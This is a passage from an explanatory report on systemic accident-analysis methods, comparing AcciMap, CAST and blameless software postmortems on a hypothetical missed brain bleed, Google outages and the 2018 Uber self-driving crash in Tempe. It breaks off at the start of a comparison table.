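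The path also branches at the radiologist's miss. The software had left the scan in the unflagged pile, and an update had made it worse on scans from that machine. The supplier had not tested the update on that machine before releasing it, the regulator had not required such a test, and the law exempted updates from review. So the same missed bleed traces back both to a decision about salaries and to the rules on software updates, made by people who may never have heard of each other.

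### What an arrow means

The clearest test for drawing an arrow comes from *The AcciMap approach*, a guide by HPOG, which promotes human-factors methods in the oil and gas industry. An analyst may draw an arrow from A to B if B would probably not have occurred without A and no other factor is needed between them. The analyst should also check that the accident itself would probably not have occurred without A.

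The arrow from the staffing cut to the three minutes per scan is easy to justify, because with twice the staff, each radiologist would have had six minutes for each of 60 scans. It is much less certain whether six minutes would have been enough to see this bleed. The hospital could get a rough answer by mixing the scan into other radiologists' lists, giving some of them three minutes per scan and others six.

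The arrow from the extra misses to this particular miss has only an even chance of being right. If the new version misses every bleed the old one missed and an equal number of others, half of its misses would have happened with the old version too. The hospital can check this case by running the patient's scan through the old version. If the old version flags the bleed, the arrow is correct. If it doesn't, nothing above that arrow, up to the exemption in law, helps explain this accident, although the extra misses still endanger other patients.

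Two more arrows look doubtful. A radiologist with three minutes per scan might have gained little from the IT department's warning. Two weeks of later diagnoses would have included too few missed bleeds for management to be sure the software had got worse.

All these arrows look the same on the finished diagram, even if the analyst is less sure of some links than others. In *Methodological considerations in using AcciMaps and the Risk Management Framework*, Waterson and Jenkins discuss infection outbreaks that killed an estimated 90 people at an English hospital trust. They write that government targets probably put pressure on the whole system, but that their exact role is hard to pinpoint. A plain arrow from "government targets" to "infections" would not show that doubt. Waterson and Jenkins recommend recording the reasoning behind such judgements. Analysts could also use dashed lines for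 links they have not established.

Long paths are weaker than they look, even when every arrow passes its own check. Five arrows lead from the exemption in law to the radiologist's miss. Suppose that for each arrow there is an 80% chance that the effect would not have happened without the cause, and that these chances are independent. A stricter law would then have prevented the miss only about one time in three. The exemption would therefore fail HPOG's further check against the accident itself, but it would still be a contributing factor under ICAO's definition, which requires only that the accident would have been less likely or less severe without it. In the Dhaka case, the Asian Railway Association is even further from the van driver, and it is hard to believe that better follow-up by the association would probably have prevented the crash.

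This would not have troubled Rasmussen and Svedung much, since they wrote that the criterion for an AcciMap would "not be a truthful representation of facts". They wanted to identify the people who could have changed the outcome by deciding differently, so that someone could improve the system. That is a reasonable way to choose what to improve, but it is unfair for a court or a newspaper to treat the same arrow as proof that the regulator caused the delay.

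### One recommendation for each level

HPOG tells analysts to look for factors that somebody could change, control or compensate for, write at least one recommendation for each, and name the party who must act. One recommendation for each level of the scan case might be:

- **Government:** Parliament should require suppliers to show that an update does not make detection worse on any scanner. A rule about results will date less quickly than a detailed rule about testing.
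- **Regulators:** The regulator should ask for separate test results for each model of scanner.
- **Company management:** The hospital board should not approve a staffing cut based on new software until the department has measured how many bleeds its radiologists miss at the new pace.
- **Technical and operational management:** Department management should run a set of scans with known bleeds through every update before anyone uses it on patients.
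- **Processes and activities:** Department management should let radiologists call in a colleague whenever the queue leaves them less than five minutes per scan.
- **Equipment:** The supplier should restore the old version for the affected scanner until the new one passes the test.

The recommendation for the radiologist's level goes to the manager, who has to pay for the colleague. None of the six recommendations is for the radiologist to be more alert, but the method doesn't prevent an analyst from adding one that is. Hamim and colleagues used their AcciMap of the Dhaka crash to make recommendations to ministries and regulators, but they also recommended training drivers and making them more aware of traffic rules.

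Rasmussen and Svedung also warned that improvements based on a map of one accident will very likely be ad hoc. The hospital would learn more by mapping several missed bleeds and seeing which factors recur. If the staffing cut appears on every map and the update on only one, the board's recommendation should probably come first.

### How AcciMap and CAST differ on the same case

The AcciMap repeats much of the CAST table, but it loses mainly the feedback loop between the regulator, which relied on reports, and the hospitals, which were not counting misses. On a CAST diagram, the analyst can draw the missing report as a gap in the line from the hospital up to the regulator. HPOG's rules allow only arrows that point down towards the outcome, so the analyst cannot draw the loop. In the six-level layout, an arrow from the equipment has to point up, but the diagram still traces influence on one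 accident and does not show how information circulates. Rasmussen and Svedung's method includes a separate diagram for that, the InfoMap, which shows objectives passing down and information on the actual state of the work passing up.

Hamim and colleagues found the same gap when they applied both methods to the Dhaka crash. Both analyses showed that nobody had stopped passengers from riding on the outside of the train, but only the CAST analysis showed that nobody had reported the practice to higher authorities. They derived 36 recommendations from CAST and 24 from the AcciMap. They say an analyst can include feedback in an AcciMap, but the method has no list of control and feedback flaws to remind the analyst to look for it.

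An AcciMap also has no set place for what people believed. The CAST table had a column for it, so an analyst had to find out why management expected the software's accuracy to last. On the AcciMap, "halved the evening staff" can stand with no explanation beyond the board's instruction. HPOG suggests phrases such as "operator failed to monitor temperature" for the lower levels, but advises that factors at the organisational level should not focus on particular individuals. An analyst who followed that advice could write "radiologist failed to notice the bleed" on the map, as the hospital did in its first report, and the only improvement would be the arrows leading into that box.

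AcciMap has no built-in list of failure types, so analysts can use it for a hospital, a railway or a police operation with little change. This also leaves them more room to reach different results. Branford gave several people the same accident and the same guidelines, and each participant's results differed from the experts' and from the other participants'. She considered some of the differences significant and arguably unavoidable, because parts of the analysis depend on judgement. Igene and colleagues trained 15 patient-safety staff from Scotland's health service for an hour and split them into three teams. Each team mapped the same accident, in which a hospital carried out a heart procedure on the wrong patient. The factors they identified and the recommendations they made partly overlapped.

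In *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter therefore recommend adding lists of failure types suited to each field. *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap* (2017) tests such a list for guided outdoor activities, with 14 broad codes divided into 107 specific factors. A list for clinical software could include "supplier changed the product after sale", which a hospital's analyst might otherwise overlook. But a list could also lead analysts to pick familiar factors and miss new ones. CAST's extra structure does not clearly make analysts more consistent. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues found no meaningful difference between CAST and AcciMap in how far analysts agreed with their own earlier results.

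AcciMap has practical advantages. Wong and Pawlicki report that healthcare staff find it fairly intuitive, though time-consuming, but can struggle to understand and draw CAST's control structure. Rasmussen and Svedung valued their maps as a "conversation piece" for interviews. For example, a hospital manager could look at the scan map for a few minutes and point out a missing decision.

An AcciMap does not show drift, although the method grew out of Rasmussen's idea of it. Suppose a hospital cut its staff when the evening shift brought 90 unflagged scans, which allowed four minutes for each, and the number then crept up to 120. The AcciMap would show only the three minutes per scan available on the final evening. Waterson and Jenkins describe a partial solution, which is to mark each event by when it happened. The AcciMap of the shooting of Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man whom London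 police killed in 2005 after mistaking him for a suspected bomber, does this. It separates the mistakes of that morning from older problems, such as radios that did not work underground, which investigators had identified after a fire at King's Cross station in 1987.

Time labels show which events came first, but not how a workload grew or a margin shrank. An analyst needs figures over time or a simulation to show those changes. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer model in which pressure to improve performance pushes an organisation towards the edge of safety, much as Rasmussen predicted. For the hospital, a graph of minutes per scan each month would be enough.

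## What does a blameless software postmortem do, and what does it leave out?

A blameless postmortem is a written review of a software incident that assumes people acted reasonably given what they knew and looks for ways to improve the system. It takes much less work than a CAST or an AcciMap. The engineers who dealt with an outage usually write it themselves, ideally within days, and a large company may produce many each month. Companies therefore use it for failures too small to justify a full accident inquiry.

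### From Etsy to Google

John Allspaw, an engineering leader at the online marketplace Etsy, described the blameless postmortem in an influential 2012 essay, later reposted on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Companies traditionally respond to a careless engineer by firing them, keeping them away from anything dangerous, or retraining them. All three treat the person as the problem, a view that Sidney Dekker, a writer on safety and human error, calls the "Bad Apple Theory".

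Allspaw starts from the premise that an action made sense to the person at the time, because otherwise they would not have taken it, so an investigator has to find out what the person saw, expected and assumed. He takes from the book *Behind Human Error* the distinction between a first story, in which human error causes the failure, and a second story, in which the error is an effect of weaknesses deeper in the organisation.

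Leveson makes much the same assumption in CAST, that people did what seemed right to them at the time, and there too it can excuse people too readily. It also doesn't explain slips well. An engineer who accidentally types the wrong server name never thought that name was right, so it is more useful to ask whether the screen or the design of the command made the slip likely.

Allspaw also advocates what he calls a just culture, which tries to balance safety with accountability. Engineers give a detailed account of what they did, and the company does not punish them for it. If it does punish them, he argues, engineers withhold details, managers learn less about how the work is actually done, and hidden faults remain until they cause the next error. Engineers are still accountable for giving colleagues a full account and helping with the repairs. According to *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide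 emails confessing mistakes they made*, some engineers emailed the whole company to explain an error so that nobody else would repeat it.

Etsy could offer this bargain because it employed the engineers, and few website outages end in court. A hospital can promise not to discipline its radiologists, but it cannot make that promise on behalf of a court or a licensing body.

*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, sets out a routine for blameless postmortems. Writers must assume that everyone involved "had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had." Teams decide in advance which events require a postmortem, such as data loss, downtime above a threshold, or a monitoring failure. This makes it harder for a manager to decide afterwards that an embarrassing outage needs no review. Google also rewards candour. One engineer's release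 took down a critical service for four minutes before he reversed it, and he received two bonuses from colleagues and applause at a company meeting.

Blameless postmortems are still in use, though Google now combines them with Leveson's methods. In *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) open a chapter on safety engineering with a 2019 outage when people could not find most places in Japan on Google Maps. They call the original postmortem "a very good one", then turn to systems thinking to anticipate such incidents.

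### A postmortem for the scan case

Templates vary, but most include the impact, a timeline, the trigger, the contributing factors or root causes, what went well, and action items. The trigger is the event that started the incident, as opposed to the conditions that allowed it to do harm. According to Google's second chapter titled *Postmortem Culture*, in its later workbook, each action item should have an owner, a tracking number, a priority and a verifiable result, so "Improve monitoring" would not qualify.

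The hospital's IT department might write this about the missed bleed, with a few more invented details:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Impact | A patient with bleeding in the head waited nine hours for a diagnosis. Other unflagged scans from scanner 2 may contain missed bleeds. |
| Timeline | **Day 1:** The supplier's notice arrives, and IT installs the update. **Day 15, 19:37:** The radiologist opens the scan, which the software has not flagged. **19:40:** The radiologist marks it as healthy. **Day 16, 04:40:** A second radiologist finds the bleed. **11:00:** The supplier confirms that the new version misses about twice as many bleeds on scanner 2. |
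| Trigger | Probably the update. Nobody has yet run this patient's scan through the old version. |
| Contributing factors | IT had no clinical test for updates. No procedure told IT staff to forward the notice to radiology. The supplier had not tested the update on this model of scanner. |
| What went well | IT saved a copy of the version that was running that evening. |
| Action items | Ask the supplier to restore the old version on scanner 2 (systems lead, today). Run this patient's scan through the old version (data engineer, this week). Forward all notices about scan software to radiology (service desk manager, this week). Run 200 scans with known bleeds through every update before installing it (test lead, within a month). |

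This is a respectable postmortem. It blames nobody, states what IT does not know, and adds a test for future updates, but it leaves out the staffing cut. The timeline includes the radiologist's three minutes, from 19:37 to 19:40, without comment. The writers work in IT, where they see software versions and notices but not the radiologists' rota, which they couldn't change anyway.

Google's workbook warns that a team writing a postmortem alone can easily overlook important contributing factors, and recommends including everyone who took part in the incident. A radiologist who helped write this one would probably have mentioned the 120 scans.

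### Blameless and systemic are different things

People use "blameless" for three practices: withholding punishment, not naming a person as the cause, and analysing the organisation. Each can occur without the others. Etsy's confessional emails named the engineer, who was not punished. A manager can read a postmortem that names nobody, work out who made the change, and hold it against them at the next pay review. A hospital board could commission a thorough inquiry into the staffing cut and then dismiss the manager who ordered it.

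In its postmortem, the IT department doesn't name or punish anyone, but it hardly examines the hospital. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* describes a worse version, in which teams write "human error" as the root cause and investigate no further. Leaving out a radiologist's name would not protect them if they were the only one on duty.

An example in Google's workbook shows how much a good postmortem can change a finding. Engineers were using automation to retire a rack of servers. It erased the disks but failed at a later step, so they ran it again. By then its list of machines to erase was empty, and because of a bug, the automation treated the empty list as including every machine of that type. It erased all of them worldwide within minutes. Google had spare capacity elsewhere, so most users noticed nothing during the two days of repairs.

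The workbook includes a deliberately bad postmortem of this outage, which holds one engineer solely responsible, uses the phrase "careless ignorance", and proposes to "make humans less error-prone". The better version blames no individual or team. One of its action items is an alert for when too many machines go out of service, and another stops any single operation from affecting several classes of server. These items shift the focus from a person to the design of the software. The workbook praises the better version for examining flaws across several teams, but both items are technical.

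### Five whys and the root cause

Many teams look for a root cause with the "five whys", a technique from Toyota's factories. They ask why the failure happened, then ask why about each answer until they have five. Two departments at the hospital could do this honestly and end up far apart:

| | IT department | Radiology department |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the patient wait? | The software did not flag the bleed | The radiologist passed the scan as healthy |
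| Why? | The new version misses more bleeds on this scanner | The radiologist had three minutes for it |
| Why? | IT installed the update without a clinical test | The evening shift brings 120 unflagged scans |
| Why? | IT's checklist has no such test | Management had halved the evening staff |
| Why? | Nobody revised the checklist when the hospital bought the software | The board wanted savings on salaries to pay for the software |

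Both chains are plausible, and neither remedy would fix the other problem. Hyperping, a software vendor, notes in its postmortem guide that five whys assumes a single causal path. A team could avoid this by letting the questions branch, but the result would be close to an AcciMap. The limit of five questions is also a stop rule, though at least an explicit one.

Google staff have made a similar criticism of root causes. Falzone and Treynor Sloss, writing in December 2024 for USENIX, a computing association, report that Google's postmortems are full of sentences attributing an outage to "a bug combined with insufficient rate limits". The workbook introduces the disk-erasing outage in almost the same words. Falzone and Treynor Sloss find the choice of a cause subjective, as Leveson does for the Cali crash, because such an outage might have begun when the bug entered the code or when engineers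 first automated the job. They accept that fixing bugs and adding tests works, but only up to a point.

*The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) compares the two approaches on one incident. Google Maps imported a US census dataset and began showing the word "balance" next to some city names, because the census lists Indianapolis, for example, as "Indianapolis city (balance)". The original analysis found two root causes. The tool for checking datasets could not detect wrong city names, and the import policy did not specify which states the human reviewers should sample. Six states contained misnamed cities, so a reviewer who picked four of the fifty states at random would have missed all six about 59% of the time, however carefully they read.

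A later CAST explained why the policy was so loose. The import team believed it would catch any problem, because earlier datasets had been uniform, and the team had never imported census data with city names. The CAST also found that engineers were slow to withdraw the dataset, which neither root cause covered. The engineers did not think withdrawal was necessary, and responsibility was split between them and the import team.

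Barroso's talk promotes CAST, and the CAST analysis was done after the root cause analysis, so some of its extra findings may simply come from examining the incident a second time. The CAST analysis covered more of what people believed, but it went hardly any further up the company. Its control structure stops at the import and engineering teams, with no manager above them.

### What public incident reports show

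The largest collection of published postmortems is the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID). Its first report, in 2021, covered 1,803 incident reports from 598 organisations, according to ITOps Times. Verica, the company behind it, announced that only a quarter of these identified a root cause, and said that no one had taken the time to do so in the rest. A year later, when the database held nearly 10,000 incidents, Verica described a move away from root cause analysis as progress towards deeper methods. The percentage alone doesn't support either interpretation, since a report without a root cause might list ten contributing factors or none.

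Courtney Nash, who created the database, also argues in *Tales from the VOID* (2022) that root cause analysis can make people less willing to admit mistakes or speak up about risks. That is plausible, but published reports are poor evidence of what people kept to themselves.

The most important 2021 finding for overseers is that fewer than 1% of the reports examined near misses. In the scan case, a near miss happens about every second evening, when a radiologist catches a bleed that the software missed. These catches are the hospital's best routine evidence of the software's miss rate, but nobody writes postmortems for them, since the patients were diagnosed correctly.

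Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, searched more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "self-healing". The search found 459 reports, and coding reduced these to a final set of 189. The codes recorded whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, or helped or hindered the repair; whether people had to intervene; and whether automation appeared among the action items.

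Automation often played several of these roles in one incident. The VOID's announcement of the study (2024) lists ways in which automation made matters worse, including misconfigurations, unexpected interactions between components, loss of access to logs that engineers needed, and retry storms, in which programs that get no answer keep resending their requests and overload a system that is already impaired. People had to step in during 75% of the incidents, which would be about 142 of the 189.

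The 75% figure suggests that when an incident involving automation is serious enough to publish, people usually have to help end it. It doesn't measure how often automation needs human help overall, because if software restarts a crashed server in two seconds, there is usually no incident to report. Companies also choose what to publish, often with lawyers and customers in mind, and the keyword search missed any report that used other words.

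The percentage also doesn't show whether those people had the information they needed. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe a 2021 Google outage in which they did not. A program adjusted how much computing capacity each internal service could use. It received a wrong figure for one critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could step in, but it didn't notify anyone that a reduction was pending. When the reduction took effect, it caused a significant outage. The sentence "No engineer intervened" would have been true and blameless in the postmortem, but it would have omitted the fact that nobody was notified.

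### Can people stop blaming?

J. Paul Reed, a consultant, thinks postmortems can't be blameless. In TechBeacon's *Blameless postmortems don't work. Here's what does*, he argues that evolution and upbringing have given people a strong urge to blame in order to relieve discomfort, and that forbidding blame only makes a team hide it. He recommends "blame-aware" postmortems, in which people acknowledge the urge, allow for it to some extent, and then return to the incident.

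His scientific support is thin, mainly a TED talk by the researcher Brené Brown, but he gives a revealing example of a company whose postmortems stayed unhealthy despite efforts to improve them. A senior vice president held weekly meetings where managers had to explain outages and "take responsibility", so they used the team postmortems to gather evidence against each other. More self-awareness in the postmortems would hardly have helped while those meetings continued.

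Allspaw had already accepted in 2012 that hindsight bias would persist, so he and Reed disagree less than Reed's title suggests. PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem*, a guide for companies, adopts Reed's argument but still calls the practice "blameless".

An article on DEV Community, a site for programmers, argues that compassionate blame, with appropriate sanctions, is the best tool for enforcing a group's norms. Allspaw's essay partly answers this by explaining that Etsy relied on the people doing the work to say where acceptable behaviour ends, because managers cannot draw that line on their own. Somebody must still decide what happens to an engineer who crosses it.

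### Budgets, executives and unfinished work

Postmortems rarely seem to discuss budgets, deadlines or executives. Nash's study cannot show how rarely, because none of its codes covers staffing, money or schedules. The guides may help explain why. In Google's workbook, the question of whether new features are taking priority over reliability appears in the advice on repeated incidents, so a team might not ask it until after a second outage. In an imagined exchange in the workbook, a vice president says that "someone must have known beforehand this was a bad idea". An engineer tactfully suggests asking about missed warning signs instead, but neither of them asks what the vice president had decided.

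The rule against blaming individuals can also protect senior people. If a company has only one head of radiology, criticising a decision made by that office identifies the person responsible. The rule still allows a writer to describe the decision without condemning anyone, as in "The department halved its evening staff before measuring the effect on accuracy", but a junior engineer may hesitate to write that sentence.

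Action items from postmortems often go undone. Google's workbook warns that teams forget the ones they don't track formally, and that more outages follow. Google files each one as a bug, and twice a year it holds a week when the engineers who close the most win small prizes. The weakness of rewarding completion is that a target for completing action items leads people to write easy ones, as Great Circle's *The incident metrics mirage* (2026) argues.

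Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* describes a postmortem meeting whose only goal is learning. People may note ideas for repairs, but nobody expects to leave with a list of tasks. Google, by contrast, considers a postmortem without action items ineffective. The two positions are compatible if somebody turns the ideas into tasks later, but that step is easier to skip when it is separate from the meeting.

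Some evidence suggests that completing action items helps. Three years after the disk-erasing outage, Google had a similar incident, and its workbook credits the original action items with greatly reducing the damage. This is one company's account of its own success, but it describes how the changes affected a later incident, which a completion rate can't show. For example, the hospital's IT department could finish all four of its tasks on time without changing the three minutes the evening radiologist has for each scan.

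## What did systemic analyses find in automated-vehicle crashes?

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with an experimental driving system by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. An operator was at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down while a television show streamed on her phone. The NTSB investigated for 20 months, and researchers have since analysed the crash in at least nine other ways, so the methods can be compared on a single event.

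### What the car detected

The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 metres away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
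|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Standing still and travelling along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
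| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software registers an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her previous positions. As she walked across the road, it therefore kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement. Uber had also not designed the software to assume that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might be trying to cross.

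Uber had not prepared its software for jaywalkers, although it had good reason to expect them. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for such encounters.

### Why the car did not brake

Two separate decisions limited the braking. The first was to switch off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because both systems used radar on the same frequencies and the brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, re-created the crash on a closed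 course with a dummy and found that a standard XC90 either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

The second decision concerned how Uber's system responded to emergencies that required hard braking. After detecting one, the system waited one second while the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when this pause began. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision after the pause, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because it was worried about false alarms.

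Without the pause, the car would probably still have hit Herzberg. A rough calculation from the board's figures puts it about 22 metres from her when the pause began, travelling at 43 mph. Its brakes could have stopped it in about 21 metres at full force, but Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Under that limit, braking without the pause would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. The earlier prediction errors mattered more. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history and allowed for jaywalking, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

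### What the operator was doing

A camera in the car recorded the operator's gaze. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. The last glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events, but its data showed no activity at the time.

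The board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. It allowed that even a careful driver might not have seen her until the car left a bend, 3.9 seconds before the impact.

Long shifts, which accounts of the crash often mention, explain little here because the operator had been driving for about 45 minutes and the board found no sign of fatigue. Working alone probably mattered more. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. A second person might also have missed Herzberg, but few people would watch a television show while driving with a colleague beside them.

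Uber banned operators from using phones, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible offence. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking the rule, dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. In CAST terms, the ban was a control action, and managers had almost no feedback on whether operators obeyed it.

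### What the NTSB concluded

The board gives the probable cause as "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It lists three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators, and no adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that seldom fails. It attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors are insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

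The report's 19 findings are balanced differently, with two on the operator's inattention, 11 on Uber's technology or management, and three on regulators. In one finding, the board describes her distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". If the effect is typical, Uber should have planned for it, and the board says it did not. Still, complacency does not fully explain her conduct. She placed the phone in the console before leaving the garage and streamed a show for the entire trip, although her training had covered the ban on phone use. An analyst can call that negligent and still ask why Uber's last defence depended on operators never doing it.

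The NTSB's online summary of the case, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives the probable cause, contributing factors and recommendations, but not the findings. It does not mention that Volvo's braking was turned off or that Uber had removed the second operator.

Two of the six recommendations are for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to require safety reports from companies that test automated vehicles and to evaluate those reports. Two are for Arizona to require applications for testing and to have experts review them. One is for the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state officials, to urge other states to do the same. The last is for Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. None directly addresses the operator,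 but both the federal evaluation and the state applications would have to cover operators' attention. A company could satisfy much of this by watching its operators more closely.

Uber made most of its changes before the board made any recommendations. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, it had restored the second operator, kept Volvo's braking on, removed the one-second pause and installed cameras that alerted both operator and supervisor when a driver looked away. It had also created a separate safety department. The new tests were limited to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The changes followed an internal review, an outside review Uber had commissioned, and meetings with NTSB investigators. Uber expected the safety management system to take four to five years to complete, but agreed to sell the division in 2020.

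Governments responded unevenly. Pennsylvania officials said the crash significantly influenced their 2018 guidance on testing. A brick path on the central reservation had looked like a place to cross, and the city of Tempe replaced it with rocks. Arizona suspended Uber's testing but had not changed its rules by the time of the final report, so other companies could still test as Uber had.

Under those rules, the operator counted as a safeguard. Shortly before the crash, Arizona began requiring a written statement from companies that tested cars with nobody inside. Uber submitted none because it always had somebody inside. It had used the same reasoning in California, where, according to Stanton and colleagues, it argued that it needed no permit because a driver was present. California revoked the cars' registrations, and the governor of Arizona encouraged Uber to test there. The operator's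 presence had helped Uber avoid regulation before she became what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" for the company.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was the only person to receive a criminal sentence, although the board directed none of its recommendations at her. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who reviewed the case, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The decision not to prosecute Uber does not contradict the board's findings about the company, because prosecutors must prove that a particular person or company committed an offence.

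### Eight methods on one crash

Stanton and colleagues tried eight methods on the Tempe crash, looking for one that a proposed British road-collision investigation body could use. The NTSB had not yet published its final report, so they worked from its short preliminary report and news articles.

Several of the methods covered little beyond events on the road. Sequential Timed Event Plotting, which sets out each participant's actions along a timeline, runs from the operator leaving the garage to her emergency call. A fault tree, which works backwards from the collision through the conditions that had to coincide, goes as far back as repetitive shifts, working alone and trust in the automation, but does not include who had arranged the work that way.

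The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) turns Reason's Swiss cheese model into a checklist with four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for them, supervision and organisational influences. At the lowest level, the team recorded the operator's loss of awareness, her alleged viewing of the show and Herzberg's decision not to use the crosswalk. At higher levels, they recorded that Uber gave one driver too many tasks and had not identified risky behaviour in its test programme. The standard checklist has no level above the company, so Arizona does not appear. The disabled Volvo braking is classed as a precondition for unsafe acts, which treats an engineering decision as a contributor to someone else's error. Yet Volvo's simulations suggest that the braking would usually have prevented the collision whatever the operator did.

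The team's version of CAST extends further, up to Volvo's agreement to let Uber disable its system and the absence of international standards. Lower levels include the lack of federal and state rules for testing, training that did not keep operators off their phones, and the lack of any warning to the operator. The team concludes that the failures were mainly in control and less in feedback. The NTSB's final report points to feedback at least as strongly, since supervisors seldom watched the recordings and the car gave no alert during the one-second pause. The team could not have known most of this, much as Leveson lacked evidence about Moerdijk. Their account also includes little about what Uber's managers believed, the question CAST is best suited to raise.

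Their AcciMap has eight levels, 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events, and leads to 21 recommendations. Ten of these are on the four highest levels, from international bodies to regulators, and repeat three ideas: rules for vehicle automation, rules for testing it on roads, and permits. The advice to Uber is more specific. The company should analyse the driver's tasks and workload, run pilot studies with human drivers, leave the car's safety systems on, and have two drivers who regularly swap roles. Only two of the 21 recommendations concern what operators do: one driver should always be watching the road, and phones should go in the glovebox.

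Stanton and colleagues made mistakes because they worked from early information. They describe the road as unlit and recommend better lighting, but the NTSB found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her. They also write that Uber disabled Volvo's braking to avoid an erratic ride, but both companies told the NTSB that Uber's and Volvo's systems were incompatible.

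The team judged AcciMap the best of the eight methods overall. They scored each method on how many levels of a system it covers, how well it fits seven principles of accident causation, how sound it is as a method, and how practical it is. The scores are their own expert judgements. The seven principles come from Rasmussen, who also invented AcciMap, so the team acknowledges that its good score on them is perhaps no surprise. They found little evidence on the reliability or validity of most of the methods, although they consider these arguably the most important criteria. The comparison usefully shows what each method draws attention to, but it does not test whether any of them gets the causes right.

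### Why Uber wanted more miles

According to the NTSB, Uber switched to one operator so that it could run more test cars. The board did not examine why Uber wanted more cars. Carl Macrae, who studies organisational risk at the University of Nottingham, goes further in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022). He coded 48 public documents (18 from the NTSB's investigation, seven from Uber and 23 press reports) for recurring problems. He sorted them into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning what people knew) and cultural.

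The most direct answer is in the cultural group. Managers reportedly concentrated on the number of miles the cars drove themselves, a figure that the industry publicised but that was a poor measure of technical progress. Press reports linked this target to the use of a single operator and to pressure on operators to keep driving. Uber's former chief executive had said that the company would not survive unless it was among the first with self-driving cars, and the division reportedly aimed to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018. Uber later conceded that counting miles could create "perverse incentives".

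Passenger comfort may have influenced Uber's braking design. In November 2017, according to press reports, Uber set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later engineers removed some emergency braking. This is compatible with Uber's explanation to the NTSB, since hard braking for a false alarm is a bad experience for a passenger, but it adds a commercial reason that the board's report doesn't mention.

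Macrae's epistemic group includes "learning lag", his term for Uber producing incidents faster than it could study them. Staff reportedly took several days to review some serious near misses, including one in which a car drove on the pavement. A few days before the crash, a manager who had raised concerns about this advised colleagues, "do not drive the cars more than is necessary". Employees had no authority to ground the fleet themselves.

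Much of this comes from journalists' accounts of what current and former staff told them, which is weaker evidence than the car's data, and Macrae marks it with words such as "reportedly". Some of it is also hard to reconcile with the NTSB's explanation that people grow complacent when automation rarely fails. According to one press report, the fleet averaged one human intervention every one to three miles. An operator who expected to intervene that often would have had reason to stay alert. Perhaps most of those interventions were minor or happened on harder routes. This operator had completed the loop 73 times, and the NTSB describes only one disengagement on her final trip, about 19 minutes before the crash.

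Macrae's five groups contain 24 patterns, but a single problem can fit several of them. The one-second pause, for example, counts as a "disruption amplifier" because it let the danger grow, as "sensitivity smoothing" because it muted the car's response, and as "invisible automation" because the operator received no alert. Macrae built the scheme from one crash and presents it as provisional.

### The four measures applied

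| Analysis | Factors listed | Rank | Who should act | Changes afterwards |
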